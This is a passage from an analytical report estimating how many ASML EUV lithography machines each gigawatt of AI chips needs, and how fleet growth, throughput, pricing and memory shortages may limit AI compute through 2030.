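| 3-nanometre | 55,000 | 1.1 million (20 per wafer) |
| 5-nanometre and memory | 6,000 and 170,000 | about 0.9 million together |
| All | 231,000 | about 2 million |

Dylan Patel gives the total without splitting the second row. Even at 20 passes each, the 5-nanometre wafers would need only 120,000 passes, so each memory wafer must need about five. *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives similar figures, with four EUV layers for one recent generation of SK Hynix memory and five for the next. A memory wafer needs far fewer passes than a processor wafer, but there are so many memory wafers that they take up over a third of the EUV work.

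On the other side of the calculation is what a machine can do in a year. Patel assumes that it exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which he rounds up to three and a half.

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that about 109,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers would make 700,000 Rubin processors. At that rate, the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt make about 350,000 processors, so one EUV machine supports around 100,000 a year. According to the figures in the interview, a Rubin does about five times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so one machine supports roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. In one year, three and a half machines could support as much compute as OpenAI's entire fleet had in late 2025.

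The machines cost far less than the data centres that depend on them. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion and that of the three and a half machines at $1.2 billion, so each machine supports around $14 billion of new data centres every year. At Anthropic's August revenue rate of about $50 billion a year per gigawatt, the chips from one machine's yearly output would bring in some $14 billion a year for as long as they ran. Each hour of lost production on one machine delays nearly $2 million of data centre construction.

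If ASML doubled the price of a lithography machine, and a chipmaker charged the whole increase to the machine's first year of output, a gigawatt of AI compute would cost 2.4 percent more. Spread over ten years of use, the increase would be about a quarter of a percent. AI companies could easily afford far more expensive machines, so a shortage would occur because ASML couldn't build enough of them.

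### The ceiling of 200 gigawatts

The three and a half machines needed to make one new gigawatt can make another gigawatt each following year. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, about 95 percent of the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Total chip output therefore depends on all the machines in the world's fabs, while a year's deliveries determine how much output can grow.

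Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026 and expects about 700 by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. This is comparable to the capacity added each year, not the total installed. Output in 2030 would be lower because the fleet reaches 700 only at the end of the year. If an average of 650 machines were working, the ceiling would be about 185 gigawatts. ASML says a wafer can spend up to six months in production, so some of those chips would not reach data centres until 2031.

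The larger correction is for the other chips that need EUV machines, which include the main processors in phones, PCs and servers and much of the memory in all three. Chiam and colleagues put smartphone makers' orders for 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 at 437,000. At 20 passes each, those wafers alone would occupy about 15 machines. Patel says that AI will not get the whole fleet, so 200 gigawatts is only an upper limit under his other assumptions.

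### Why 75 wafers an hour?

Patel's figure for the machine's speed looks the oddest of those assumptions, because it is about a third of what ASML reports. ASML rates its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour, and its chief executive gives a figure of 230.

ASML measures the rating under favourable conditions. The rating assumes a clean collector mirror and a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, according to *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML conference slides by Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023). The dose is the light energy that reaches the wafer's light-sensitive coating, and a higher dose takes longer to deliver. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* lists an older machine at 170 wafers an hour at 20 millijoules and 135 at 30. The speed falls proportionally less than the dose rises because loading and moving the wafer takes the same time at either dose. If exposure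 time grows in proportion to dose, this machine would process about 84 wafers an hour at 60 millijoules.

Chipmakers raise the dose to avoid defects. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from the best DUV machines, so a given dose contains far fewer photons. Photons arrive at random, and when there are few, some spots get too little light. Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For EUV* describes the results as broken lines and merged contact holes. Finer patterns tolerate less of this variation. SemiWiki, a trade site, calculates that doses above 100 millijoules would keep output below 100 wafers an hour even with a 500-watt light source.

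Other losses add up as well:

- Tin from the light source gradually dirties the collector mirror, so less light reaches the wafer.
- Some chipmakers protect the mask with a thin film. The light crosses it on the way in and on the way out, so a film that lets through 90 percent costs almost a fifth of the light.
- If a layer comes out misaligned, the fab may strip off the coating and expose the wafer again. This rework takes up a pass without producing an extra layer.
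- Test and research wafers use machine time but yield no chips for sale.
- A machine in working order may still stand idle while it waits for wafers from another step.

Patel's 90 percent figure covers only part of this. It may also be slightly high for the older machines, since Semiconductor Engineering reported average availability of 85 percent some years ago. Using 85 percent raises the number of machines needed per gigawatt only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.6.

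### What the machines have achieved

The slides from Maas and colleagues provide a better test because they report how many wafers customers actually exposed. The cumulative number of exposures rose from 59 million at the end of 2021 to 111 million at the end of 2022, while the number of machines shipped rose from 127 to 181. That is about 340,000 exposures per machine in 2022, or 39 per hour, including downtime. Patel's assumption is equivalent to 67.5 per hour on the same basis.

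The 2022 average understates what a production machine could do, because it includes many older models and machines that customers were still installing. Only 51 machines exposed more than half a million wafers that year. The best one averaged over 2,900 wafers a day for a week, which would be more than a million a year if sustained.

The main models in the 2022 fleet were rated at 112 to 160 wafers an hour, so the fleet achieved roughly a quarter to a third of its rated speed. If today's machines achieve the same fraction of their rated 230, they expose between 56 and 80 wafers an hour, downtime included. Patel's assumption of 67.5 is near the middle of that range, so it is reasonable for a fleet of modern machines even though it is much lower than ASML's specification.

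Two other estimates are lower. SemiAnalysis once calculated that ten machines could support only about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. At 20 passes per wafer, that is 360,000 passes per machine a year. Chen's estimate is based on SK Hynix's March 2026 order for about $8 billion of EUV equipment, or about 40 machines. Chen assumes that half of them will serve a planned expansion of 100,000 memory wafers a month, each with five EUV layers. Each machine would then make 300,000 passes a year, or about 43 an hour at 80 percent uptime.

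But Chen's estimate is weak evidence about the machines' speed. SK Hynix may have ordered some of them for later expansions or for memory with more EUV layers, and nobody outside the company knows whether half is the right share. If only ten machines were for this expansion, the same arithmetic would give almost 90 wafers an hour.

The ceiling moves in direct proportion to real throughput:

| Throughput | Passes per machine per year | Machines per gigawatt a year | Ceiling with 700 machines, gigawatts a year |
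|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet average in 2022 | 340,000 | 5.9 | 120 |
| Patel: 75 an hour, 90% uptime | 590,000 | 3.4 | 210 |
| Double Patel's rate | 1.18 million | 1.7 | 410 |
| Rated speed: 220 an hour, 90% uptime | 1.73 million | 1.2 | 610 |

(Patel's own ceiling is 200 because he rounds 3.4 up to 3.5.)

Reaching double Patel's rate would require running the whole fleet around the clock at about 60 percent of today's rated speed. Even the best machine of 2022, in its best week, ran about a tenth below that pace, and the fleet as a whole ran far below it.

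Throughput should improve somewhat by 2030, which Patel says he left out for simplicity. ASML (2025) expected customers to add about 30 percent more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with roughly the same number of new machines, because the new ones were faster. ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) says that a model rated at 260 wafers an hour will arrive in 2027, and that customers are buying upgrades to raise the output of machines they already own. If real throughput rose by a third, to 100 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need about two and a half machines and the ceiling would be around 275 gigawatts. Higher doses for finer patterns could cancel part of that gain.

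### Passes and yield

The number of passes per gigawatt is also uncertain, but plausible changes to it affect the answer less. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's first 3-nanometre process needed far more EUV layers than the version most customers later adopted. A gigawatt would need 3.8 machines if each 3-nanometre wafer took 25 passes instead of 20, and 2.9 machines if each took 15.

Memory is more likely to raise the number of EUV machines needed per gigawatt. According to DIGITIMES, ASML believes strong demand is moving memory makers to newer processes, which use more EUV layers. If each memory wafer needed seven EUV passes instead of five, the requirement would rise to about four machines per gigawatt. For processors, newer High-NA EUV machines, which have a larger numerical aperture, may reduce the number of passes. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Intel found it could replace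 three exposures with one on some layers.

The number of wafers a gigawatt needs depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A Rubin processor contains two large pieces of silicon, each close to the maximum area that an EUV machine can print at once. A wafer has room for about 60 such pieces, enough for 30 processors if every piece worked. The figures from Chiam and colleagues work out to only six or seven processors per wafer.

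Low yield can't be the only reason, because the same wafers also have to supply other processors, network switches and optical components for the rack. The bank UBS estimates that these other parts take about a third of the wafers for Blackwell Ultra, the previous Nvidia generation, according to iTiger's *TSMC Reaps Huge Gains from AI Infrastructure Boom*. UBS's total is 3,500 wafers a month per gigawatt, or 42,000 wafers if production is spread over a year. Patel's figure of 61,000 for Rubin is about 45% higher.

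Rubin racks contain more advanced silicon, so the two estimates may differ. But the gap between six processors per wafer and a possible 30 suggests that Patel either assumed poor early yields or estimated cautiously. If better yields cut the number of 3-nanometre wafers by a third, a gigawatt would require 2.8 machines.

The ratio will also change with each generation of chips, because chips that draw more power per wafer need fewer wafers to fill a gigawatt. By the figures above, each Rubin processor accounts for about 2.8 kilowatts of data centre capacity, compared with 2.1 for a GB300. A forecast in gigawatts for 2030 assumes that chips made then will use silicon and power in the same proportion as Rubin.

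### Why does Enverus expect so much less?

In June 2026, the energy data company Enverus estimated that 25 gigawatts of AI chips would be produced in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 gigawatts. The central estimate is an eighth of Patel's ceiling. Haubert (2026), in *The Binding Constraint*, reports that AI used 20 to 25 percent of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and should use about 30 percent by 2030.

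AI's share of the machines explains the larger part of the gap. Thirty percent of 200 gigawatts is 60 gigawatts, so the share accounts for a factor of 3.3 and leaves a factor of 2.4 unexplained. With Patel's fleet of 700 machines, Enverus's 30 percent would be 210 machines producing 25 gigawatts, or 8.4 machines per gigawatt instead of 3.5.

Lower throughput could explain some of that. At the fleet's 2022 average throughput, 210 machines would support about 36 gigawatts, roughly the top of Enverus's range. To reach 25 gigawatts, Enverus must also assume fewer machines or more passes per gigawatt, or measure gigawatts differently. If it counts only the power the chips draw, and not cooling or other equipment, data centres with 25 gigawatts of chips would draw more than 25 gigawatts in total.

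Even so, the base case looks too low. Patel estimates that about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity would come online in America in 2026. Some of that may not be for AI, but it seems unlikely that the whole world would produce only a little more four years later with more than twice as many EUV machines. His ratio fits the present better, since it implies that a quarter of the 250 to 300 machines in early 2026 could support 18 to 21 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

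AI's 30 percent share of the fleet matters most. Kearl argues in *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand* that makers of phones, cars and consumer electronics have already claimed the existing machines, so AI chip production can grow only as new machines arrive. But that argument doesn't lead to a 30 percent share. The fleet should gain more than 400 machines by 2030. If AI kept its present share of the old machines and got all the new ones, it would have about 70 percent of the fleet, enough for 140 gigawatts a year at Patel's ratio. It would end up with 30 percent only if about two thirds of the new machines went to other products.

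Some of them will. Phone makers are moving to newer processes that need EUV too, and ordinary servers need more memory. On the other hand, AI companies have been outbidding phone makers for wafers, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027. AI's share of all EUV work is lower because other processes and most memory also serve other markets. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of advanced processor silicon in 2025. (Enverus's share is probably higher partly because it includes memory.)

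At Patel's ratio, an AI share of 30 to 70 percent would allow 60 to 140 gigawatts of AI chips a year in 2030. If real throughput stayed at the 2022 average, the range would be 36 to 83 gigawatts.

### How much do AI companies want?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. This would take about 180 machines working all year for OpenAI alone, a quarter of the expected fleet. That much capacity is also twice what Enverus expects the entire AI industry to get.

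The quarter that OpenAI would need is a share of everything that EUV machines make, including chips for phones and PCs. Patel finds it reasonable because he expects OpenAI to have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell chips deployed in 2026, but that is a share of AI chips alone. If AI gets 30 percent of EUV capacity in 2030, OpenAI's 52 gigawatts would take 87 percent of all AI chips. If AI gets 70 percent, OpenAI would still need 37 percent of the chips, about one and a half times its expected share of Blackwell.

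OpenAI's rivals have similar plans. Elon Musk has spoken of putting 100 gigawatts of AI compute a year into space by 2028 or 2029, which would occupy 350 machines. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. Together the four would want 256 gigawatts a year. At Patel's ratio of 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could not produce that much even if they made only AI chips. If the machines achieved twice the throughput he assumes, meeting the same demand would take a little under two thirds of them.

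## How many lithography machines will ASML build, and will they be enough?

Dylan Patel's estimate of 700 EUV machines by the end of 2030 depends on how many ASML builds each year. In March 2026 he thought even very aggressive expansion by suppliers would bring output to only a little over 100 a year by the end of 2030. Four months later, ASML was looking into building about 110 in 2028.

### Targets that kept rising

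In November 2022, ASML (2022) told investors that it would raise its capacity to 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. ASML calls these machines low-NA to distinguish them from the newer High-NA model. The company had just been through the Covid chip boom, when it could meet only about half of demand at the peak, according to *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026).

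Customers did not need 90 machines a year by 2025. DIGITIMES had reported in April 2022 that ASML was on track to ship 55 EUV machines that year. In 2025, ASML shipped only 44 low-NA machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML held much of the planned expansion in reserve until demand for AI chips picked up.

In April 2026, ASML (2026) expected to ship at least 60 low-NA machines that year and at least 80 in 2027, if customers wanted them. Later that month its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means".

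By July, ASML had raised its figure for 2026 to around 65 machines. It planned a 30 percent increase in 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. In October it said these increases would not fully meet demand in either year and that it was looking for ways to build even more machines in 2028. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) puts the possible addition at perhaps a dozen.

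| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (Dylan Patel) | 70 | 80 | – |
| April 2026 (ASML) | at least 60 | at least 80 | – |
| July 2026 (ASML) | 65 | 85 | 110, under study |
| October 2026 (ASML) | 65 | 85 | more than 110, perhaps about 120 |

ASML has not disclosed how large the shortfall will be. At the start of December, *ASML Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, still reported ASML's October position. TSMC, ASML's top customer, said in July that it did not expect an equipment shortage to hold back its expansion. TSMC said this three months before ASML's warning, but its statement may also mean that some chipmakers will get most of the equipment they want while others go short.

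Patel's figure for 2026 has held up well, since ASML expects to ship four or five High-NA machines on top of the 65. His figure for 2030 was soon out of date. He had argued that the supply chain is too specialised to expand quickly, and that suppliers had not tried to expand because they did not believe demand would grow so much. If the second reason was right, the forecast was bound to rise once suppliers came to expect that demand. Chipmakers then told ASML they would need more machines, and within months ASML had raised its plans.

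A forecast of ASML's output is therefore partly a forecast of what ASML and its suppliers will believe about demand. Those beliefs can be wrong in either direction. The 2022 plan called for far more machines in 2025 than customers ended up wanting. But ASML expects sales of €44 to 45 billion in 2026, already within the range it projected in 2022 for 2030, as reported in Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. A limit on 2030 output derived from today's plans could easily be off by tens of machines a year.

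Patel was too cautious about the date of the shortage as well. He expected ASML to become the bottleneck in 2028 or 2029, while ASML expects to fall short from 2027. (That does not yet make lithography the binding limit on AI compute, because chipmakers may be even shorter of something else.)

### How fast the fleet grows

Shipments of low-NA machines should rise by almost half in 2026 and by 30 percent in each of the next two years. The number of machines in use grows more slowly because there are already so many. Starting from 275, the middle of Patel's range for early 2026, and assuming that ASML builds 110 a year from 2028 and that chipmakers retire none, the fleet would grow like this:

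| Year | Machines added | Fleet at year's end | Growth of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% |
| 2029 | 110 | 645 | 21% |
| 2030 | 110 | 755 | 17% |

So although ASML may reach the output Patel forecast for 2030 two years early, the fleet at the end of 2030 would be only about 8 percent larger than he forecast. His ceiling of 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year would rise in proportion, to about 215. If ASML built another dozen machines a year from 2028, the fleet would reach roughly 790.

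Faster growth after 2028 would matter more. If ASML kept adding 30 percent a year, it would build about 143 machines in 2029 and 186 in 2030, and the fleet would reach 864. By Patel's ratio, that fleet could support slightly less than the 256 gigawatts a year that OpenAI and three rivals might want, even if it made only AI chips.

### Clean rooms or mirrors?

ASML intends to reach 110 machines a year in its existing buildings. Fouquet and the finance chief, Roger Dassen, explained how on the July investor call, transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML is moving prototypes and research machines out of the clean-room spaces where it builds its machines. It is also trying to shorten the time each machine spends in the clean room.

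The two measures can substitute for each other. At 65 machines a year and a cycle time of 22 weeks, about 28 machines are under construction at any moment:

65 × 22 / 52 ≈ 28

If each low-NA machine occupies a cabin for its whole cycle time, ASML needs 28 cabins for them. To build 85 machines a year in the same cabins, ASML would have to cut the cycle time to about 17 weeks. To build 110, it would have to cut the cycle time to 13 weeks, or free up eight more cabins at 17 weeks. These figures are rough because ASML does not publish its number of cabins, but they suggest that moving a handful of research machines to free up cabins is worthwhile.

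Patel says the difficulty lies further up the supply chain. Of an EUV machine's four main parts, the light source is made in San Diego by ASML's subsidiary Cymer, and the stage that moves the mask is made in Connecticut. The stage that moves the wafer and the optics, which are mostly made by Zeiss, come from Europe. Each machine has about 18 mirrors by his count, so building 110 machines a year would take almost 2,000 mirrors. Any flaw in a mirror's curve or thin layers can ruin it. He guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people on this work and says that nobody can train more of them quickly. He estimates that more than ten thousand companies are involved, including the suppliers' own suppliers.

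Fouquet told investors in October that the supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor. He has an interest in reassuring them, but he and Patel could both be right about different years. Dassen said in July that suppliers had already invested heavily in the parts that take longest to make, and that ASML was now getting the most out of those investments. The 2022 plan was for 90 machines a year. The 85 planned for 2027 are within that number, so assembly may well be the main constraint for now. The 110 or 120 for 2028 would exceed it, and Patel's concerns could apply from then on.

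ASML's deliveries depend on giving Zeiss an accurate forecast in advance, as a recent mistake shows. In 2025 ASML expected to sell far fewer immersion DUV machines (the most advanced of the older type, which print through a film of water) and had Zeiss prepare for the lower number. Demand rose instead, and ASML started 2026 with weak deliveries that it had to make up in the second half. It now expects to ship about 130 in 2026, as many as in 2025. The error delayed many machines by some months, but ASML and Zeiss recovered within a year.

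Chipmakers also need immersion machines to make AI chips, because most of the layers on an advanced wafer do not need EUV. A chipmaker that received its EUV machines on time but not its immersion machines could not finish a wafer. ASML plans the same two increases for immersion machines, which would bring output to about 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028.

To add floor space, ASML broke ground in September 2026 on a large site in Eindhoven, but the first phase is not expected to be complete until 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). In 2025, officials and the company had talked about moving the first employees there in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML accelerates 50-football-fields-size mega expansion plans in the Netherlands* describes a campus of at least 357,000 square metres for 20,000 additional employees, and lists the overloaded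 Dutch power grid and nitrogen problems among the hurdles.

The site will add little to the supply of AI chips this decade. If ASML started building a machine there in mid-2029, the machine would ship around the end of that year at the present cycle time. Reassembly and testing at the customer's fab take months, and the first wafers could then spend up to six months in production, so the chips would be ready late in 2030.

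### More wafers from each machine

Counting machines understates the wafer capacity ASML adds, because newer models are faster. Some of the machines it delivered in 2026 were the older NXE:3600D. In 2027 nearly all will be its successor, the NXE:3800E, with a few of the even newer 3800F. Dassen said that 30 percent more machines would therefore add about 45 percent more capacity than the 2026 deliveries did. If so, the average machine delivered in 2027 will be about 12 percent faster than the 2026 average.

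ASML has also been making its models faster, and in April it raised the rated speeds of both the 3800E and the 3800F by 10 wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware calculates that each 3800F could make 21,600 more exposures a month than a 3800E if it ran at its rated speed day and night. Customers got a quarter to a third of rated speed from the 2022 fleet, and at that level the gain would be 5,400 to 7,200 exposures a month.

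These improvements can make the fleet's capacity grow noticeably faster than the number of machines. Suppose the machines in use at the start of 2026 are rated at an average of 160 wafers an hour, about the top rating in the 2022 fleet, and those delivered in 2028 at an average of 250. The fleet's total rated capacity would then grow by 31 to 36 percent a year through 2028, while the number of machines grows by about 25 percent a year. Actual output would grow more slowly if finer patterns required higher doses of light.

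A stronger light source would help with that problem. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in early 2026 and expects it to allow 330 wafers an hour by 2031. Current sources produce about 500 watts, according to Patel. Doubling the power makes the machine only 43 percent faster at its rated dose, because loading and moving each wafer takes as long as before.

The gain should be larger in practice. The 3800E processes 230 wafers an hour, or one every 15.7 seconds. Doubling the source's power would raise that to 330 an hour, or one every 10.9 seconds. If the extra power halves the exposure time and changes nothing else, exposure takes about 9.5 of today's 15.7 seconds and handling takes the other 6.2. At twice the rated dose, exposure would take 19 seconds, so today's machine could process about 143 wafers an hour. With the stronger source it could process 230, or about 60 percent more. Chipmakers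 that use high doses would therefore gain the most, but the stronger source will add hardly any wafers before 2031.

Upgrading existing machines adds capacity much sooner than building new ones. ASML says many upgrades are mainly software, so chipmakers do not have to stop their machines for long or find more space in their fabs. ASML offers upgrades for every version of its EUV machines and plans more for 2027 and 2028. If upgrades made a fleet of 425 machines 5 percent faster, they would add as much capacity as about 21 machines of average speed, more than the dozen that ASML is trying to add in 2028.

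ASML's revenue from service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third, when it was about €400 million above the company's forecast. Part of this revenue comes from service, so the total is only a loose guide to how much capacity the upgrades added. The same machine also can't be upgraded indefinitely, since an old model's optics and stages limit how fast it can run.

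ASML is also developing a High Productivity Platform, which should arrive in the early 2030s according to IO+'s *The limits of innovation* (2026). ASML introduces a new platform only every ten to fifteen years.

### What a machine costs

Published prices for a standard EUV machine differ by a factor of two. Khaleej Times gives $200 million, and RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026) says one can cost $300 million. In March, Patel put the price at $300 to 400 million and expected it to be $400 million by 2028, up from $150 million for the first machines. Jacob's *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (2026) gives $400 million for a High-NA machine.

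ASML received about $4.6 billion for 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about $270 million each. At that average, Patel's range looks high for a standard machine today and $200 million looks low, though it may have been right for older models. The average price will rise in 2027 because ASML will have sold its last 3600Ds and customers pay more for faster machines.

In the past, ASML's prices rose roughly in line with throughput, so customers paid for the additional wafers but got other improvements, such as more accurate alignment between layers, at no extra charge. Patel called ASML one of the most generous companies in the world because it priced its machines this way even though no other company could have supplied them.

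ASML has begun to use more of its pricing power. Dassen said in July that its machines were worth more to customers in a shortage, which gave the company more room to raise prices. By October it had finished negotiating with its main customers. The higher prices will show up partly in 2027 and fully from 2028, because machines take so long to deliver. ASML has not published the size of the increase.

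Higher prices are unlikely to put off many buyers, and they give ASML and its suppliers more reason to expand. But ASML negotiates with each customer rather than selling its scarce machines to the highest bidder. It asks for down payments that Dassen described as "enough to hurt" if the customer cancels, and it decides how far ahead it will take orders.

### Why ASML does not expand faster

ASML's shareholders would bear most of the cost if it built too many factories, while other companies would get most of the benefit if the extra machines turned out to be needed. A dozen more machines would bring ASML about $3.2 billion at the third quarter's average price, but by Patel's figures they could support around $170 billion of new data centres each year if all of them made AI chips. AI companies therefore have more reason than ASML's shareholders to want extra factories.

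ASML expanded after the Covid boom, and three years later it was shipping fewer standard EUV machines than it had expected to ship in 2022. The spare capacity became useful in 2026 only because a new boom began. Patel says people across the chip industry remember earlier busts, and that each company in the supply chain tends to prepare for somewhat less demand than its customers report. If every supplier in a long chain does this, the suppliers furthest from AI developers will prepare for much less demand than the developers actually have.

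Interest in buying a machine also doesn't always become an order. In July ASML had orders for almost all of its 2027 output but fewer than 110 orders for 2028. Dassen said the company was preparing to build 110 machines that year anyway, because of what customers had told it. By October more orders for 2028 had come in, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. Buyers have a reason to exaggerate during a shortage, since a chipmaker may ask for ten machines in the hope of getting seven, though large down payments make exaggerating more expensive.

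ASML is not yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. It first wants to find out whether customers will be ready for the machines and how many it can build. Dassen also did not want to fill those years with early orders and then have to turn away customers who order later. One such customer could be Musk's Terafab, a planned chip factory that Intel has joined and that could become a large buyer of EUV machines.

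Chipmakers are cautious about expanding too. When Musk presented Terafab, he complained that Samsung, TSMC, Micron and others would expand only at a rate they were comfortable with, much more slowly than he wanted. According to van Gerven, even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has only encouraged TSMC to double its most advanced capacity over the next decade, whereas ASML's plans would almost double the world's EUV fleet by the end of 2028. These growth rates are only loosely comparable, because memory makers are also buying many of the machines and newer processes need more EUV layers. Still, if TSMC expanded no faster than Huang suggested, it would need fewer new machines than ASML's plans might seem to provide.

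Investors also have doubts about whether companies can keep financing AI at this pace. ASML's share price fell from more than 45 times expected earnings in June to about 30 times in October, even as analysts raised their forecasts. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, attributed the fall mainly to scepticism about the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029.

ASML will present new long-term plans to investors on 10 June 2027. Its machines take more than a year to deliver, so one ordered that day would arrive in the second half of 2028 or later. Any production increase ASML announces then will mostly affect output in 2029 and 2030.

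## Which limit binds first: lithography, memory, packaging, power or money?

ASML can fall short of its customers' orders without holding back AI if something else runs out first. Suppose that in one year the world could make enough processors for 30 gigawatts of AI compute, enough memory for 20 and enough power equipment for 40. Companies would then install 20 gigawatts, even if more processors were available. Making more memory would raise that total to at most 30 gigawatts, where processors would become the limit.

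In the March interview, the two Patels say the scarce input to AI compute was packaging around 2023, then power and data centres in 2024 and 2025. Dylan Patel says these were all quicker to expand than the chip factories, which became the next bottleneck.

### What was scarce in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of three components went to the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025:

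| Component | Basis for the supply estimate | Supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, 3 to 5 nanometres | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices, scaled up for other makers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron's figures for the size of the market | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' figures for capacity at the end of each year | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

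To get the shares, Epoch AI added Nvidia's and AMD's unsold stock to its estimates of chip sales. It then worked out the components used from each chip's size, its memory and the proportion of chips that fail. It also allowed for TSMC making the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaging it about 8 weeks before, so the wafers for chips made in 2025 came from a period that began in September 2024. Many of these inputs are guesses, so Epoch AI ran the calculation repeatedly, drawing a value for each from a range.

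Epoch AI concludes that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main bottlenecks in 2025. AI chip designers' high shares of HBM and CoWoS packaging are weaker evidence for this than they look, because hardly anyone else buys either, so these companies would use almost all of the supply even in a glut. Lithography was clearly not the limit that year. AI designers' share of advanced wafers, about an eighth, is more informative than the other two shares because they could have raised it by outbidding phone makers. That figure leaves out the EUV work on memory, but Enverus, which seems to include it, still put AI's share of all EUV passes at only 20 to 25 percent. ASML also had spare capacity in 2025.

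Epoch AI's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the Patels' recollection that power was the bottleneck that year. Packaging and memory may have limited how many chips factories could finish, while power limited how soon some buyers could switch them on. If power had been the tighter limit worldwide, finished chips would have piled up unused.

### Memory

AI chips need fast memory to keep their processors supplied with data. One stack of HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), has 2,048 connections that each carry about 10 billion bits a second, or 2.5 terabytes a second in total. Ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, by Dylan Patel's figures, so HBM is 20 to 40 times faster.

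HBM's speed takes up a lot of silicon. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, but a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, so each phone that Apple doesn't make frees enough wafer area for 3 or 4 gigabytes of HBM.

Memory makers were badly prepared for the demand. They lost money in 2023 and, according to Dylan Patel, built no new fabs for three to four years. Then models began to handle long texts and agent sessions, which take up far more memory. According to the market researcher TrendForce, DRAM contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 percent in the third, and are expected to rise another 20 percent in the fourth (IT之家, *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, 2026). Together these increases would triple the price in nine months.

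The average buyer has paid less than that. DRAM makers' revenue rose by only 24.5 percent in the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), so average prices cannot have risen 40 percent unless shipments fell. Long-term contracts probably explain much of the gap, since nearly half of purchases now come under a price ceiling. Prices still rose steeply over the full year. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* (2026) reports that the operating margin of Micron's core data centre business went from 25 to 85 percent. Its costs therefore fell from 75 to 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as they would if prices rose fivefold and unit costs stayed the same.

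Nvidia's reported plans are a more direct sign that memory is the binding limit. IT之家 relays reports that the company may use 8 layers of memory instead of 12 in the HBM stacks of Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin. Each processor would have a third less memory, but the same supply of memory chips would equip 50 percent more processors. Nvidia would gain from this only if it could get the extra processors made and packaged, so if the reports are right, memory is scarcer than the capacity to make or package processors.

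Memory's share of AI spending is less certain. In March, Dylan Patel put it at about 30 percent of the largest technology companies' capital spending for 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gives 47 percent for the big cloud companies in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, when it forecasts that their total spending will grow by half. The 2027 figure is probably too high. By TrendForce's figures, $53 of every $100 the cloud companies spend in 2026 goes to things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150 for every $100 spent in 2026, but only $48 of it would go to things other than memory. They would therefore spend less on processors, buildings and power than the year before, even though TSMC is preparing to package far more chips for them.

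### When will the memory shortage end?

The three big memory makers expect the memory shortage to last for years. SK Hynix says demand will exceed supply through 2030, and customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung expects a deeper shortage in 2027 and thinks supply will still be tight in 2028 (CNA, 2026, *Samsung sees chip shortage worsening, but keeps investors in suspense on returns*). It has already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, and customers keep asking for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Micron expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026 and says it cannot yet see when the market will return to balance.

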